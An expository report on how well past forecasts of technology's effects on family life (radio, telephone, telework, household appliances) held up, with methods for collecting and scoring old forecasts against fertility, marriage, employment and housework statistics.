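# How well people forecast technology's indirect effects on family life: appliances, contraception, automation and the internet, and what follows for AI

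## What these forecasts claim and what they are checked against

Before his death in 1959, the American sociologist William Ogburn forecast that continued progress in technology would double the average American family's income, after inflation, between 1950 and the end of the century. Average family income more than doubled over that period.

Another sociologist, Otis Dudley Duncan, recorded the forecast in *William Fielding Ogburn*, an obituary published by the Society for the History of Technology. It is harder to say whether technology caused the doubling. About one American wife in four had a job or was looking for one in 1950, and about six in ten did by 2000, so part of the gain came from wives' earnings rather than from better machines raising their husbands' pay. But machines in the home may have helped wives take those jobs, in which case technology contributed to that part of the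 gain too.

For well over a century, people have forecast how technology would change the family. They have expected appliances to abolish housework, contraceptives to change marriage, factory machines to put fathers out of work and the internet to lead office workers to work from home. Many now expect artificial intelligence to bring changes as large. Most of these forecasts combine a claim about what the technology does with a claim about how people will react to it.

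A first-order effect is what a technology does directly for its users. An electric washing machine, for example, washes clothes faster and with less effort than a tub and scrubbing board. A second-order effect follows from how people respond to the first-order effect, as when some wives spend the hours they save on a paid job. Less time per load is first-order, but fewer hours of laundry a week is second-order, because it depends on how much the family washes, and a family with a machine may decide to change its shirts every day.

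A forecast that washing machines will put more women into paid work assumes a causal chain of five links:

1. The technology arrives: a firm sells a washing machine that works.
2. People adopt it: most households buy one.
3. It has its direct effect: each load takes less time.
4. People change their behaviour: some wives use the time to earn money.
5. A national figure moves: the share of women with jobs goes up.

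Any link can break. Ogburn described the second one breaking in a 1947 article, excerpted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*. Engineers could already send a newspaper by radio to a machine that printed it in the home. But a paper delivered by post was cheap, and only farmers with electricity could use the machine. Those farmers might prefer to buy something else, and the radio already gave them the news for less. The fifth link can break even when people are willing to change, if too few of them do. A few thousand wives could find jobs because of a washing machine, and change their lives, without changing the national figure.

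Longer chains are also less likely to be right because the uncertainty in each link compounds. If each of five links has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

### Where the study of indirect effects came from

Ogburn did more than anyone to make the social effects of technology a subject of study. He taught at the University of Chicago, directed the research for a presidential committee's *Recent Social Trends* (1933), and led the government study *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), the first official American attempt to forecast technology and its social consequences. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin 2010) reconstructs his method. Ogburn distinguished the use of an invention from its effect. One car driving through a town has no particular social effect, but tens of thousands of cars meeting at a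 crossroads produce accidents, and then a movement to prevent them. He also distinguished immediate effects, on the people who make and use a thing, from "derivative" effects on institutions such as the family, which he thought were larger and slower. Later writers make a similar distinction between first-order and second-order effects.

In practice the method produced lists, such as the 150 effects of radio that Ogburn published with his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan in 1933. Some are specific (transmission favoured contraltos over sopranos) and some are barely effects at all (morning exercises "encouraged a bit"). The entries about the home are modest: talks to mothers on child care, a smaller gap between schooled children and their parents, and housework and isolation made more pleasant. Almost none of the 150 has a size or a date attached, and most describe what radio was already doing,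 so a reader can agree with nearly the whole list and learn little about how well Ogburn and Gilfillan could forecast.

Ogburn could also start from an institution and look for the inventions that had altered it. Duncan remembered that Ogburn enjoyed speculating about a link between the tin can and the falling birth rate.

Ogburn's best-known idea, cultural lag, is that when two parts of a society fit together and one changes first, they fit badly for a time. He thought technology usually changes first, and customs, laws and families follow. He applied this to the family as early as 1922. On a farm, a wife's spinning, sewing and food-making were worth about as much as her husband's work, and marriage was partly the choice of a business partner. Factories took much of that work away, and family life had not yet adjusted. Ogburn thought the adjustment was slow because the position of women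 depends on arrangements between husbands, wives and children as well as on industry, and those arrangements can stay the same while industry changes. In the washing-machine case, a household might own the machine for twenty years before employers, schools and husbands adapted to a wife with a job.

The idea of cultural lag is a useful warning against checking a forecast too soon. It is much less useful for making forecasts, because it predicts a delay but not how long the delay will last. Godin notes that Ogburn admitted he could not measure the lags he described in 1922, and a forecaster who can always say that society is still catching up cannot be proved wrong. In *Cultural Lag*, Briggle and Mitcham object to the phrase "catching up" because it makes adjusting to a technology sound like a technical chore, when it involves decisions about what a good life is.

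The phrase "second-order consequences" owes much to the space programme. In 1962 NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences a grant to study how space exploration might change American life, including in ways nobody intended. According to the Academy's *Space Exploration and Society*, the project led to Raymond Bauer's book *Second-Order Consequences* (1969), written with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp. Its subtitle calls it a methodological essay, and it deals mainly with how to detect indirect effects and how space technology passes into other industries. Family life is only one of several fields it covers. An earlier book from the project, *Social Indicators* (1966), probably matters more here because it argued for regular measures of how well a society is doing. Researchers have since built many such series, some on family structure.

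By the 1970s this work was called technology assessment, and Joseph Coates, who ran a programme for it at the National Science Foundation, had given it a formal definition. The definition, reproduced in *Technology Assessment* from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), stresses consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". Coates also wrote the most quoted causal chain about the family, which Porter sets out in *Technology Assessment* as six orders of consequences. Television entertains people at home, so they stop going out to clubs and bars. Neighbours no longer know one another well, and then they find it hard to act together and feel isolated. Family members come to rely on each other for nearly all their emotional needs. Husbands and wives cannot meet the demand, and some divorce. Coates wrote similar chains for the car and the refrigerator, which also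 end in divorce. Porter calls the chains semi-serious, but they show how easily a plausible story can be made to reach any conclusion.

### The measures

This report checks the last step in each forecast, the effect on family life, mainly against six statistics collected by others. For 1960 and after, the American values below come from federal vital statistics and labour-force surveys. The values for 1900 are rougher, with birth figures estimated by the economic historian Michael Haines and housework figures reconstructed by the economist Valerie Ramey, whose series ends in 2005.

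| Measure (United States) | About 1900 | About 1960 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fertility rate, children per woman | 3.6 (white), 5.6 (Black) | 3.65 | 1.6 (2024) |
| Marriages per 1,000 people | 9.3 | 8.5 | 6.1 (2023) |
| Divorces per 1,000 people | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 (2023) |
| Births to unmarried mothers, share of all births | no national count | 5% | 40% (2023) |
| Home production, women aged 18–64, hours a week | 47 | 41 (1965) | 29 (2005) |
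| Women with a job or seeking one | about 20% | 38% | 57% (2024) |

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. The rate is distorted when people start having children earlier or later than before. Suppose every woman has exactly two children, but the average age at which mothers give birth rises by a tenth of a year each year. Fewer births then fall in each calendar year, and the rate is 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 for as long as the postponement lasts. Something similar happened in the United States, where the rate fell to 1.74 in 1976, yet women born in the early 1950s, who were in their twenties at the time, ended up with close to two children each. Anyone who used the 1976 rate to check a forecast of "fewer children" would have overstated the fall.

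The starting year matters just as much. The fertility rate fell to a little over two births per woman in the 1930s and climbed to nearly 3.8 in 1957, so 1960 is close to the peak of the baby boom. Almost any forecast of falling births looks accurate when measured from that year.

Marriage and divorce rates per 1,000 people are cruder measures because the 1,000 includes children and, for divorce, unmarried people. Between 1960 and 1970 the marriage rate rose by a quarter, from 8.5 to 10.6, but the rate per 1,000 unmarried women rose only from 73.5 to 76.5. Most of the increase in weddings came from there being more people of marrying age. The divorce rate in the table is close to its 1960 level, but a smaller share of adults is married now. Per 1,000 married women, the divorce rate rose from about 9 in 1960 to a peak near 23 around 1980, and is now between 14 and 15. The national divorce count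 also leaves out several states, including California.

The non-marital share of births can rise because total births fall. From 1970 to 1975, the birth rate of unmarried women fell from 26.4 to 24.5 per 1,000, but their share of all births rose from about 11% to 14% because married women were cutting back faster. More than half of unmarried women who give birth now live with a partner, so the share also doesn't measure how many mothers are on their own.

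Home production means unpaid work for the household: cooking, cleaning, laundry, shopping, managing the household and caring for its members. Women's average hours can fall simply because more women have jobs. If housewives do 50 hours a week and women with jobs do 25, raising the share of women with jobs from 20% to 60% lowers the average from 45 hours to 35, even though neither group does less. Men's hours matter too. In Ramey's figures they rose from about 4 a week in 1900 to about 17 in 2005, so a good deal of the work women stopped doing was still being done.

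Women's employment usually means the participation rate, the share of women who have a job or are looking for one, whether they work ten hours a week or fifty. Because the rate covers everyone aged 16 and over, an ageing population lowers it. Among women aged 25 to 54, the rise since 1960 is much steeper, from 43% to about 78%. The 1900 figure is probably too low, since census takers often missed wives who worked on the family farm, took in lodgers or sewed for money at home.

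### Right about the outcome, wrong about the cause

We need to check both whether a forecast's outcome happened and whether the technology caused it. Someone who said in 1920 that washing machines would send wives out to work would look right today. But over the following century girls stayed longer at school, offices hired millions of clerks, women's wages rose, contraception improved, families shrank and Congress banned sex discrimination in hiring. Any of these could have raised the share of wives in paid work without the washing machine.

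The second verdict depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the technology. Gilfillan wrote in 1945 that the effect of an invention is what remains after subtracting "that which would have been done without it, using its substitutes". For the washing machine, the substitutes include commercial laundries, which many city families already used. IAIA considers causes and effects in such systems extremely difficult to establish, even in hindsight.

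Ogburn tried to estimate an invention's share of a later change that also has other causes. He reckoned that if four influences contribute to a first change and six to the next, the original invention accounts for one-tenth of the later change. He seems to have added four and six. If the influences on each change count equally and the invention acts only through the first change, its share is one-quarter of one-sixth, or one twenty-fourth.

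He also argued, correctly, that convergence helps the forecaster, because an outcome that many inventions favour is more likely to happen. But it also makes it harder to tell what any one invention caused. Take again the chain that holds 33% of the time, and suppose that when it breaks, the figure still has an even chance of moving as forecast for other reasons. The forecast comes true about 66% of the time, but in half of those cases the cause is not the one the forecaster gave.

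Forecasters can even succeed without explaining what causes a trend. Duncan reports Ogburn's view that social trends seldom change direction suddenly, so extending the trend of the last thirty years is often good enough. This method did badly with births, which fell, rose and fell again within a lifetime. The divorce rate also changed direction, which is a problem for Coates's chain of effects leading from television to divorce. By 1960 nearly nine in ten American homes had a set, and divorces per 1,000 people then rose from 2.2 to 5.3 by 1981. The chain would have looked correct that year, but the rate has since fallen by more than half, while Americans kept their televisions.

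## How to collect and score an old forecast

Most old forecasts, like Coates's television chain, can look right or wrong depending on how someone checks them. The scorer decides which forecasts to check, what their words meant, and which figure and year to compare them with, and any of these choices can reverse the verdict. It helps to make the choices in a fixed order, and as many as possible before looking up what happened.

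### Collecting the forecasts

Famous forecasts are the wrong ones to collect. Lists of them often include Charles Duell, the head of the US patent office, who supposedly said in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented". There is no evidence that he said or believed it, according to ANZ Bluenotes (2017), an Australian bank's news site. Other forecasts on these lists are real but were included because they turned out badly. In 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down the patents on Alexander Graham Bell's telephone for $100,000, and according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) he is now known for the worst decision in American business history. The lists leave out the worthless patents that company presidents sensibly turned down.

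Old forecasts are subject to survivorship bias, because the ones still in circulation are not typical of the ones people made. Suppose people made 100 forecasts about radio and 40 came true. If a magazine reprints the nine silliest failures and one uncanny success, its readers will think that one forecast in ten comes true. The bias can also make forecasters look more accurate than they were, since futurists like to reprint the forecasts they got right.

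Hindsight bias affects the scorer. Once people know how something turned out, they think it was more predictable than it was, and they misremember their own forecasts to match. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel how likely various results were. When they later asked the students to recall their answers, most overstated the probabilities they had given to results that had happened. A forecaster's later account is therefore poor evidence of the original forecast, and a scorer should use only text written at the time.

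Careful reviewers can still end up with a biased sample. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) went back to four surveys, run between 2005 and 2011, in which experts had judged statements about life in 2020. They reported the original votes, which most reviewers of forecasts don't. But they chose the eight topics themselves, and several of the experts they interviewed again had given answers that held up, so their review can't be used to work out how often the experts were right.

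The best source is a complete, dated list of forecasts published before anyone knew the outcomes. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 100 technical forecasts for the year 2000 are a good example. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* reports that more than half had not happened by then.

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool showed how to build a list of old forecasts when none exists. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), he and his students searched official documents, trade publications, speeches and marketing literature for statements about what the telephone would do. They found 186 predictions made over 65 years. According to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), Pool sorted them into four groups: predictions only of how people would use the telephone, predictions of a use and a resulting change in society, predictions of a change in society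 from wide use that didn't describe the use, and a leftover group for the others.

The sorting matters because predictions about society are harder to get right. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that American predictions of a technology's effects in those years were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Pool's best forecasters had thought about the market for the telephone as well as the engineering. He also noted who made the forecasts. Those claiming that telephones would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not telephone engineers or the police.

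Book and Frontani applied Pool's method to 244 statements about the internet that appeared in the press and in one influential book between 1993 and 1995. These predictions focused even more on uses than those Pool collected, and predictions about the family take up about one page of the seventy-page appendix.

A year later Janna Quitney Anderson and her students at Elon University in North Carolina built a much larger collection, the *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, with support from the Pew Research Center. It holds more than 4,200 statements that about a thousand people made between 1990 and 1995. The team began with a list of 200 well-known internet figures, searched books, newspapers and the web for eight months, and took any prediction they found, whoever had made it. They left out statements without a clear date and recorded where each of the others had appeared. They also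 warned in *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* that many of the quotations had passed through reporters and editors, who may have changed them.

The database is a good place to start, with some precautions. Elon University acknowledges that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, are slightly over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions, so it is safer to count each person once per claim. Family is not one of the database's eight topics, so a search has to use headings such as relationships, telecommuting and e-learning. Neither team graded its collection. Elon thought it was too soon, and Book and Frontani judged most of the statements they collected impossible to measure as worded.

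### Rewording them

Vague wording makes a forecast hard to refute, and people in power often choose it for that reason, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Other people are vague because they aren't thinking about being checked. Most of the statements in Book and Frontani's collection had vague time frames like "in the years ahead".

A forecast needs five parts before anyone can score it. Most old forecasts lack at least one, so the scorer needs a rule, independent of the outcome, for filling the gap.

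| Part | Question | If the forecaster left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Which figure would show it? | Use the closest published series. If there is none, the forecast cannot be scored |
| Direction | Up or down? | If the context doesn't make it clear, the forecast cannot be scored, unless it claims a large change either way |
| Size | By how much? | Accept any clear move in the right direction. Put a number on words such as "sharply" before looking at the data |
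| Place | Where? | Use the country the forecaster was writing about |
| Date | By when? | Check twenty years after publication, and note whether a later date changes the verdict |

The date rule is arbitrary, but it is better than no rule because a forecast's score can depend on when it is checked. A million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, so a forecast that the telephone would end farm families' isolation could look quite good in 1920 and poor in 1940.

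For example, in 1994 the writers Esther Dyson, George Gilder, Jay Keyworth and Alvin Toffler predicted that putting advanced computing in everyone's hands would, among other things, "expand family time" (reprinted by Elon University). They gave a direction but no measure, size, place or date. A fair rewording is that American parents would spend more hours a week with their children in 2014 than in 1994. The writers might say they meant something richer, such as meals together or less tiredness, but a scorer can check this version.

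Forecasts that give numbers are much easier to score. In the mid-1990s Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be on the internet by 2000, and in 1994 Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, forecast 300 million by the end of the decade. The usual counts are roughly 250 to 280 million at the end of 1999 and 360 to 410 million at the end of 2000. Cerf was close whether the decade ended in 1999 or 2000, and Negroponte's guess was more than double the count.

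Many forecasts also contain several claims, which are best scored separately. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* notes this problem in its own survey. One statement was that the internet would enlarge people's social networks and that this would increase trust, and many experts agreed with the first claim but not the second. If the first claim proved right and the second wrong, a single score would not show the difference.

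After that, the wording should stay fixed. David Karpf, a political scientist who rereads old issues of *Wired* for their predictions, warns in *The Curse of the Long Boom* that people who reinterpret a prediction afterward to make it come out right learn nothing from it. Ideally, one person rewords the forecast and another looks up the figures.

### Scoring the outcome

Each forecast gets one of four outcome scores. A hit means the forecast event happened by the date, at about the size forecast. A part hit means the figure moved at least half as far as forecast, or only some of the claims came true. A miss means the figure moved less than half as far as forecast, or in the opposite direction. "Cannot be scored" is for forecasts with no usable measure. Part hits will be common, because most predictions fall between wholly right and wholly wrong, according to *What we got wrong*, a review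 of past forecasts from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS).

An accurate forecast is impressive only if it was hard to get right. Comparing it with two simple baselines shows how hard it was. The first assumes no change, so the figure on the forecast date will be the same as on the day the forecast was written. The second assumes that the trend continues, so the change over a past period as long as the forecast's own, or over as much of that period as the figures cover, will repeat. Both baselines may use only figures from before the forecast, and each gets an outcome score too.

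Extending the trend is often a harder baseline to beat than assuming no change, but both can fail badly for births. In 1957, extending the rise of the previous nineteen years would have put the American total fertility rate at 5.4 in 1976, and assuming no change would have put it at 3.8. The actual rate was 1.74. A forecaster who had said 3 in 1957 would have beaten both baselines and still been far too high.

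Predictions of change may not be more accurate than predictions of no change. Wise found that the two came true about equally often.

### Scoring the cause

The cause score records whether research attributes the change to the technology. This requires estimating what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The most common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that got a technology early with the change in places that got it late.

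In this invented example, power lines reached one group of farm counties in 1941 and another in 1951, and nobody could run an electric washing machine before the lines came. The figures are the share of wives with paid jobs.

| | 1940 | 1950 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early counties | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Late counties | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +3 points |

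Between 1940 and 1950, the share of wives with jobs rose from 12% to 20% in the early counties, or 8 points. In the late counties, which had no washing machines, it rose from 10% to 15%, or 5 points, perhaps because wages went up or the war changed what employers wanted. The same things would probably have raised the share in the early counties by about 5 points too, which leaves 3 points for the machine. Comparing the two groups only in 1950 would give 5 points, which is too many because the early counties were already 2 points ahead in 1940.

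This comparison assumes that, without the machines, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate beforehand. If the early counties had been pulling ahead throughout the 1930s, the 3-point estimate would be suspect.

That check can't catch the method's main failure, which happens when something else arrives in the same places at the same time. Power lines also supply factories. Suppose clothing factories opened in half the early counties soon after the lines came, and the share of wives with jobs in those counties rose from 12% to 22%. In the other half it rose from 12% to 18%. The average rise is still 8 points, so the table above doesn't change. But in the early counties without a factory the rise was 6 points, only 1 more than in the late counties. The 1930s figures wouldn't reveal the problem, because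 the factories came with the electricity, so a researcher would have to know about the factories to find the mistake. Even the remaining 1-point difference reflects the combined effect of everything the lines brought, including electric light, refrigerators and water pumps.

A field experiment avoids much of this, because the researchers decide who gets the technology. In the HomeNet project, which the National Academies describe, social scientists at Carnegie Mellon University gave more than 100 households in Pittsburgh a computer, a modem, an extra phone line and internet accounts, and followed a matched group of families who got nothing. The comparison separates the effect of the computer from the effects of income and education. But it can't show what happens when everybody has a computer, and most indirect effects on the family depend on that. For example, a mother in Pittsburgh could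 have a computer in 1996 but no employer willing to let her use it for work.

The four cause scores are:

- Supported: the best studies credit the technology with a substantial part of the change.
- Disputed: good studies disagree, or the technology could not have brought the change about without some other large cause.
- Not supported: researchers looked and found little or no effect.
- Untested: nobody has looked with a proper comparison.

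A forecast that missed can still be scored "supported" for cause, because the technology may have pushed the figure in the predicted direction while something larger pushed it the other way.

### One forecast through every step

In September 2004 the Pew Internet & American Life Project emailed a list of technology experts, asked them to judge a set of predictions about the next ten years, and invited them to pass the survey on to colleagues. It received 1,286 responses. One prediction was that by 2014, as telework and home-schooling expanded, the line between work and leisure would "diminish significantly" and this would "sharply alter everyday family dynamics". Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* reports that 56% agreed, 17% disagreed, 9% challenged the prediction and 18% did not answer.

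**Collecting.** The forecast is easy to collect because it has a date and Pew published it, with its votes and the other statements, in January 2005. It is less clear whose forecast it was. The researchers wrote the statements to provoke reactions and did not necessarily believe them, so the forecasters are the 720 or so people who agreed. They were an unusual group, since about half of all respondents had been online before 1993. Dozens wrote that the predicted change was already happening, so the forecasters were probably generalising from their own homes.

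The idea came partly from the earlier database. Louis Rossetto, who edited *Wired*, wondered in 1995 what neuroses would come out when working at home brought families back together. The online diarist Justin Hall thought having parents around would strengthen the family. The astronomer and writer Clifford Stoll thought working at home would turn a house into a prison.

Elon University's January announcement, *The future of the Internet* (2005), made the experts' forecast for family life sound stronger than their ratings did. According to the announcement, nearly 1,300 experts forecast "fundamental changes" to foundations of society, including family life. Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005), in *The Future of the Internet*, report that the same experts had rated how much the internet would change eleven institutions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Families averaged 6.2, which put them ninth, well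 behind workplaces at 7.8.

**Rewording.** The statement gives a date, 2014, and the obvious place to test it is the United States. It contains three claims: telework and home-schooling will grow, the line between work and leisure will fade, and family dynamics will change sharply. The first two are easy to match with statistics. "Family dynamics" has no measure, and the statement gives no direction of change, so we need a stand-in. The simplest is how many more workdays parents and other workers spent at home. If that number hardly rose, telework can't have sharply altered everyday life in most families, but family life may have stayed much the same even if the number rose a lot.

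"Sharply" needs a number too. A reasonable threshold is at least ten more workdays in every hundred worked at home than in 2004. Choosing it with knowledge of the pandemic makes the choice suspect, but any threshold from 5 to 24 would give the same verdicts for 2014 and 2023.

The figures below come from federal surveys, except those for full workdays at home, which the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimated. Their estimates are for the mid-1990s, 2019 and later, so the entries for 2004 and 2014 are interpolations.

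| Measure (United States) | About 2004 | About 2014 | After 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full workdays done at home | 4% | 6% | about 60% (May 2020), 28% (2023) |
| Workers who mainly work at home | 3.6% (2005) | 4.5% | 17.9% (2021), 13.8% (2023) |
| Workers who did any work at home on a day they worked | 19% (2003) | 23% | 35% (2023) |
| Children who are home-schooled | 2.2% (2003) | 3.4% (2012), 3.3% (2016) | 3.4% (2022–23) |

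The second row leaves out people who work at home one or two days a week. The federal home-schooling survey switched from telephone to post between 2007 and 2012, which may account for some of the reported rise in home-schooling.

The claim that telework and home-schooling would grow had proved correct by 2014, but extending the earlier trends would have predicted growth just as well. Home-schooling rose from 1.7% in 1999 to 2.2% in 2003, and extending that trend gives about 3.6% for 2014, close to the real figure. The share of people mainly working at home rose from 3.0% in 1990 to 3.3% in 2000, which gives 3.7% for 2014, a little low but in the right direction.

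The claim about the line between work and leisure did worse. The share of workers doing any work at home on a working day rose by 4 points in eleven years, which is too small a rise if "significantly" also means ten points. But several respondents complained about parents glancing at work email during dinner, and time diaries probably don't capture that.

The claim about family dynamics was also wrong. The share of full workdays worked at home rose by about 2 percentage points, and the share of children home-schooled by about 1. A forecast of "no change" would have been more accurate than the 56% of experts who agreed with the claim, and so were some of the experts who objected. Peter Eckart, who worked for a Chicago charity, expected that most parents would not want to home-school and that most workers would still leave home for work but spend some hours or days working at home. That described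 the country well ten years later.

The verdict is very different after 2020, and it also depends on what "sharply" means.

| Reading of "sharply" | 2014 | May 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A big change for the families who did it | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| At least ten more workdays in a hundred done at home than in 2004 | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Most workdays done at home | Miss | Hit | Miss |

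The first reading is useless because it makes the forecast true if even one family rearranges its life. The other two give different results only for 2023. Home-schooling makes little difference on any date. It jumped in the autumn of 2020, when about 11% of households with school-age children told the Census Bureau they were home-schooling, but by 2022–23 it was back at its 2012 level, according to the federal education survey.

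In 2004, one anonymous sceptic thought ten years was too short for such a change and suggested "perhaps in two decades", which was correct on the middle reading.

Whether a predicted outcome happened should be scored separately from whether the technology caused it. In 2007–08, 56% of a group of experts backed a statement predicting that by 2020 well-connected professionals in richer countries would have willingly given up the boundary between work hours and personal time, and that this would be good for them. Vogels and her co-authors later called the statement "indisputably true" because the pandemic had sent so many Americans home to work. As a score of the outcome, this is too generous, because the statement included "willingly" and most of these people had no choice. It also doesn't show whether the internet caused the change.

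For the 2004 statement, we can estimate what would have happened without the pandemic. The share of full workdays worked at home had been doubling every seventeen or eighteen years, so it would have reached about 8% by 2023. The actual share was 28%, so by this estimate the pandemic added about 20 of the 24 points gained since 2004. But the pandemic could not have moved most of that office work into the home without fast home internet and video calls, so it is just as reasonable to say that the internet was necessary for nearly all of the increase. Because each cause increased the other's effect, there is no correct way to divide the increase between them.

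Difference-in-differences doesn't help much either. The pandemic reached every part of the country within weeks, so no place was affected late enough to serve as a comparison. Researchers can compare people who can work at home with people who can't, but the first group earns more and has more schooling, and the pandemic affected the two groups differently in many other ways. Researchers have asked whether working at home changes how many children people have, but birth rates don't measure what people in 2004 meant by "everyday family dynamics."

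Some of the experts had doubted the causes from the start. One agreed with the outcome but attributed it to the BlackBerry, an early phone with email, and to the internet, because neither telework nor home-schooling had really caught on.

The table uses the middle reading of "sharply". The first row is the one to count in a tally, because the forecast was for 2014. Counting the second would let the forecasters choose their year after seeing the results.

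| Forecast, made in 2004 | Checked in | Outcome score | Rival that did as well | Cause score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telework and home-schooling sharply alter everyday family dynamics | 2014 | Miss | Both did better | Untested |
| The same | 2023 | Hit, on a stand-in measure | Neither | Disputed |

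## Household appliances and hours of housework

Unlike the telework forecast, which had a date but no clear measure, most forecasts about housework give no date but can be checked against weekly hours of work. Thousands of American women have recorded those hours in diaries since the 1920s.

### The forecasts

In *The Woman of the Future*, an interview for *Good Housekeeping*, Edison (1912) forecast that the housewife would be "neither a slave to servants nor herself a drudge". In the full passage, reprinted in the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Edison's Speculations on the Future*, he predicted that housewives would depend less on servants, that their work would be lighter, and that there would be less of it, so that a large part of women's energy could go into "broader, more constructive fields".

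The electrical industry mainly advertised the first claim. In the same year its trade association told wealthy households that a wired home had "a tireless electric servant-of-all-work", and reminded them how hard it was to find good help, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electric Appliances for the 1912 Home*. A Westinghouse advertisement, reproduced in Scientific American's *Photo Friday electric utilities for the household*, offered a way to keep house "with less help, or perhaps none at all". The Milwaukee Free Press declared in a 1915 headline that *Electrical Devices Have Ended Drudgery in Homes*, two years before a count found electricity in only 24% of American dwellings.

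The reformer Charlotte Perkins Gilman expected housework to move out of the home. She argued in 1903 that homes already got their water through shared pipes, and that bakeries and food factories were taking over cooking in the same way.

Christine Frederick, household editor of the Ladies' Home Journal from 1912 to 1919, wanted to keep housework in the home and organise it like factory work. According to History Matters' *The New Housekeeping*, she and other home economists promised that scientific methods would make housework quicker and less tiring, but the new methods often relied on the unpaid work of the wife alone. Frederick timed herself washing dishes and found that a better sink saved about 15 minutes per dinner.

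Hardly anyone forecast how many hours a week appliances would save a family. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) quotes one exception, a 1920 article in the Ladies' Home Journal called "Making Housekeeping Automatic". According to the article, appliances would save a family of four 18.5 hours a week, including 8.5 on meals and 7.75 on cleaning, dishes, washing and ironing.

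By the 1950s sociologists were explaining the change instead of forecasting it. Cowan (1976), in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, names William Ogburn and Meyer Nimkoff's *Technology and the Changing Family* (1955) as a classic statement of the usual view. In this view, families had once made most of what they needed, and had protected and entertained their members. Industry took over nearly all of this and left families with shopping, raising small children and calming one another down. Housewives had very little to do, and ideas about women had not caught up, which was a case of Ogburn's cultural lag. We don't score this view because it isn't a forecast, but we can use the diaries to check whether machines and factories had left housewives with so little work.

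### What the diaries show

In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported in Scientific American that the hours full-time housewives spent on housework had not fallen as household appliances spread. They did about 52 hours a week in 1924 and about 55 in the 1960s.

Vanek's early figures came from studies that Congress funded under the Purnell Act of 1925. Researchers around the country asked women, most of them farm wives, to write down everything they did, 24 hours a day for seven days. Vanek compared twelve of these studies, covering more than 3,000 housewives, with a national diary survey from 1965. Diaries are much better evidence than people's estimates of how long they usually spend on things. In several surveys that asked for such estimates, the answers added up to between 187 and 250 hours a week, more than the 168 hours in a week.

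Economists objected that the early samples were not typical of the country. Busy women might not have replied, for example, or the farm wives who did might have had fewer children than average. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, tried to correct for the differences. She started from a 1920s survey in Oregon whose published tables were detailed enough to show how hours varied between families. For a married woman without a job, the result was roughly:

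Hours a week = 44.1 + 1.9 for each child + 16.9 if the youngest was under one + 6.9 if the youngest was between one and five + 6.1 if she had never attended high school

She then put national averages into the equation. In 1900 the average housewife had 1.94 children at home, 13% had a baby, 31% had a youngest child between one and five, and about 95% had never been to high school. That gives 44.1 + 3.7 + 2.2 + 2.1 + 5.8, or about 58 hours. The averages for 1960 give 52.5 hours, and the nationally representative 1965 survey found 51.8. Nearly three-quarters of the estimated fall between 1900 and 1960 comes from housewives having more schooling, and the rest from their having fewer children.

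The estimate for 1900 is less reliable than it looks. It assumes that a woman with a given family and education worked as long in 1900 as a similar woman did in the 1920s, so it would miss any time that gas or running water saved in between. The only direct check is a survey of 60 Pennsylvania families from 1912 to 1914, in which housewives estimated their own work at 56 hours a week, close to Ramey's figure of 56.7 for 1910. The comparison between the 1920s and 1965 is much more reliable because the figures for both periods come from diaries. An equation fitted to the 1965 diaries also comes close to the earlier record, predicting 51.8 hours for the Oregon women, who recorded 52.7.

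The Oregon tables also show which homes had electricity and plumbing. After allowing for children and schooling, women with both spent the same time on housework as women with neither. The margin of error is about three and a half hours either way, so a small saving is possible, but not one close to 18.5 hours. This isn't an experiment, and families with electricity may have had bigger houses to clean. A study of Australian homes in 1997 also found no link between appliances and hours of housework.

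Ramey went on to estimate hours for everyone else.

| Home production, hours a week (United States) | 1900 | 1965 | 1975 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| of whom without jobs | 54.9 | 51.6 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| of whom with jobs | 14.3 | 26.8 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Men aged 18–64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Whole population, including children | 16.4 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 18.5 |

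Women's weekly hours of housework fell by 6 between 1900 and 1965 and by nearly 12 more by 2005, while men's rose by 13 between 1900 and 2005. The early figures for men and for women with jobs rest on a few small studies. The low figure for women with jobs in 1900 is plausible, though, because most of them were single and lived with their families or in boarding houses, where somebody else cooked.

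The average for the whole population rose by two hours, partly because children, who do little housework, fell from 40% of the population to 25%. Hours per household fell by 38%, while the number of people per household fell by 44%. A 1900 forecast that the average home would need much less housework would have been right, mainly because households became smaller.

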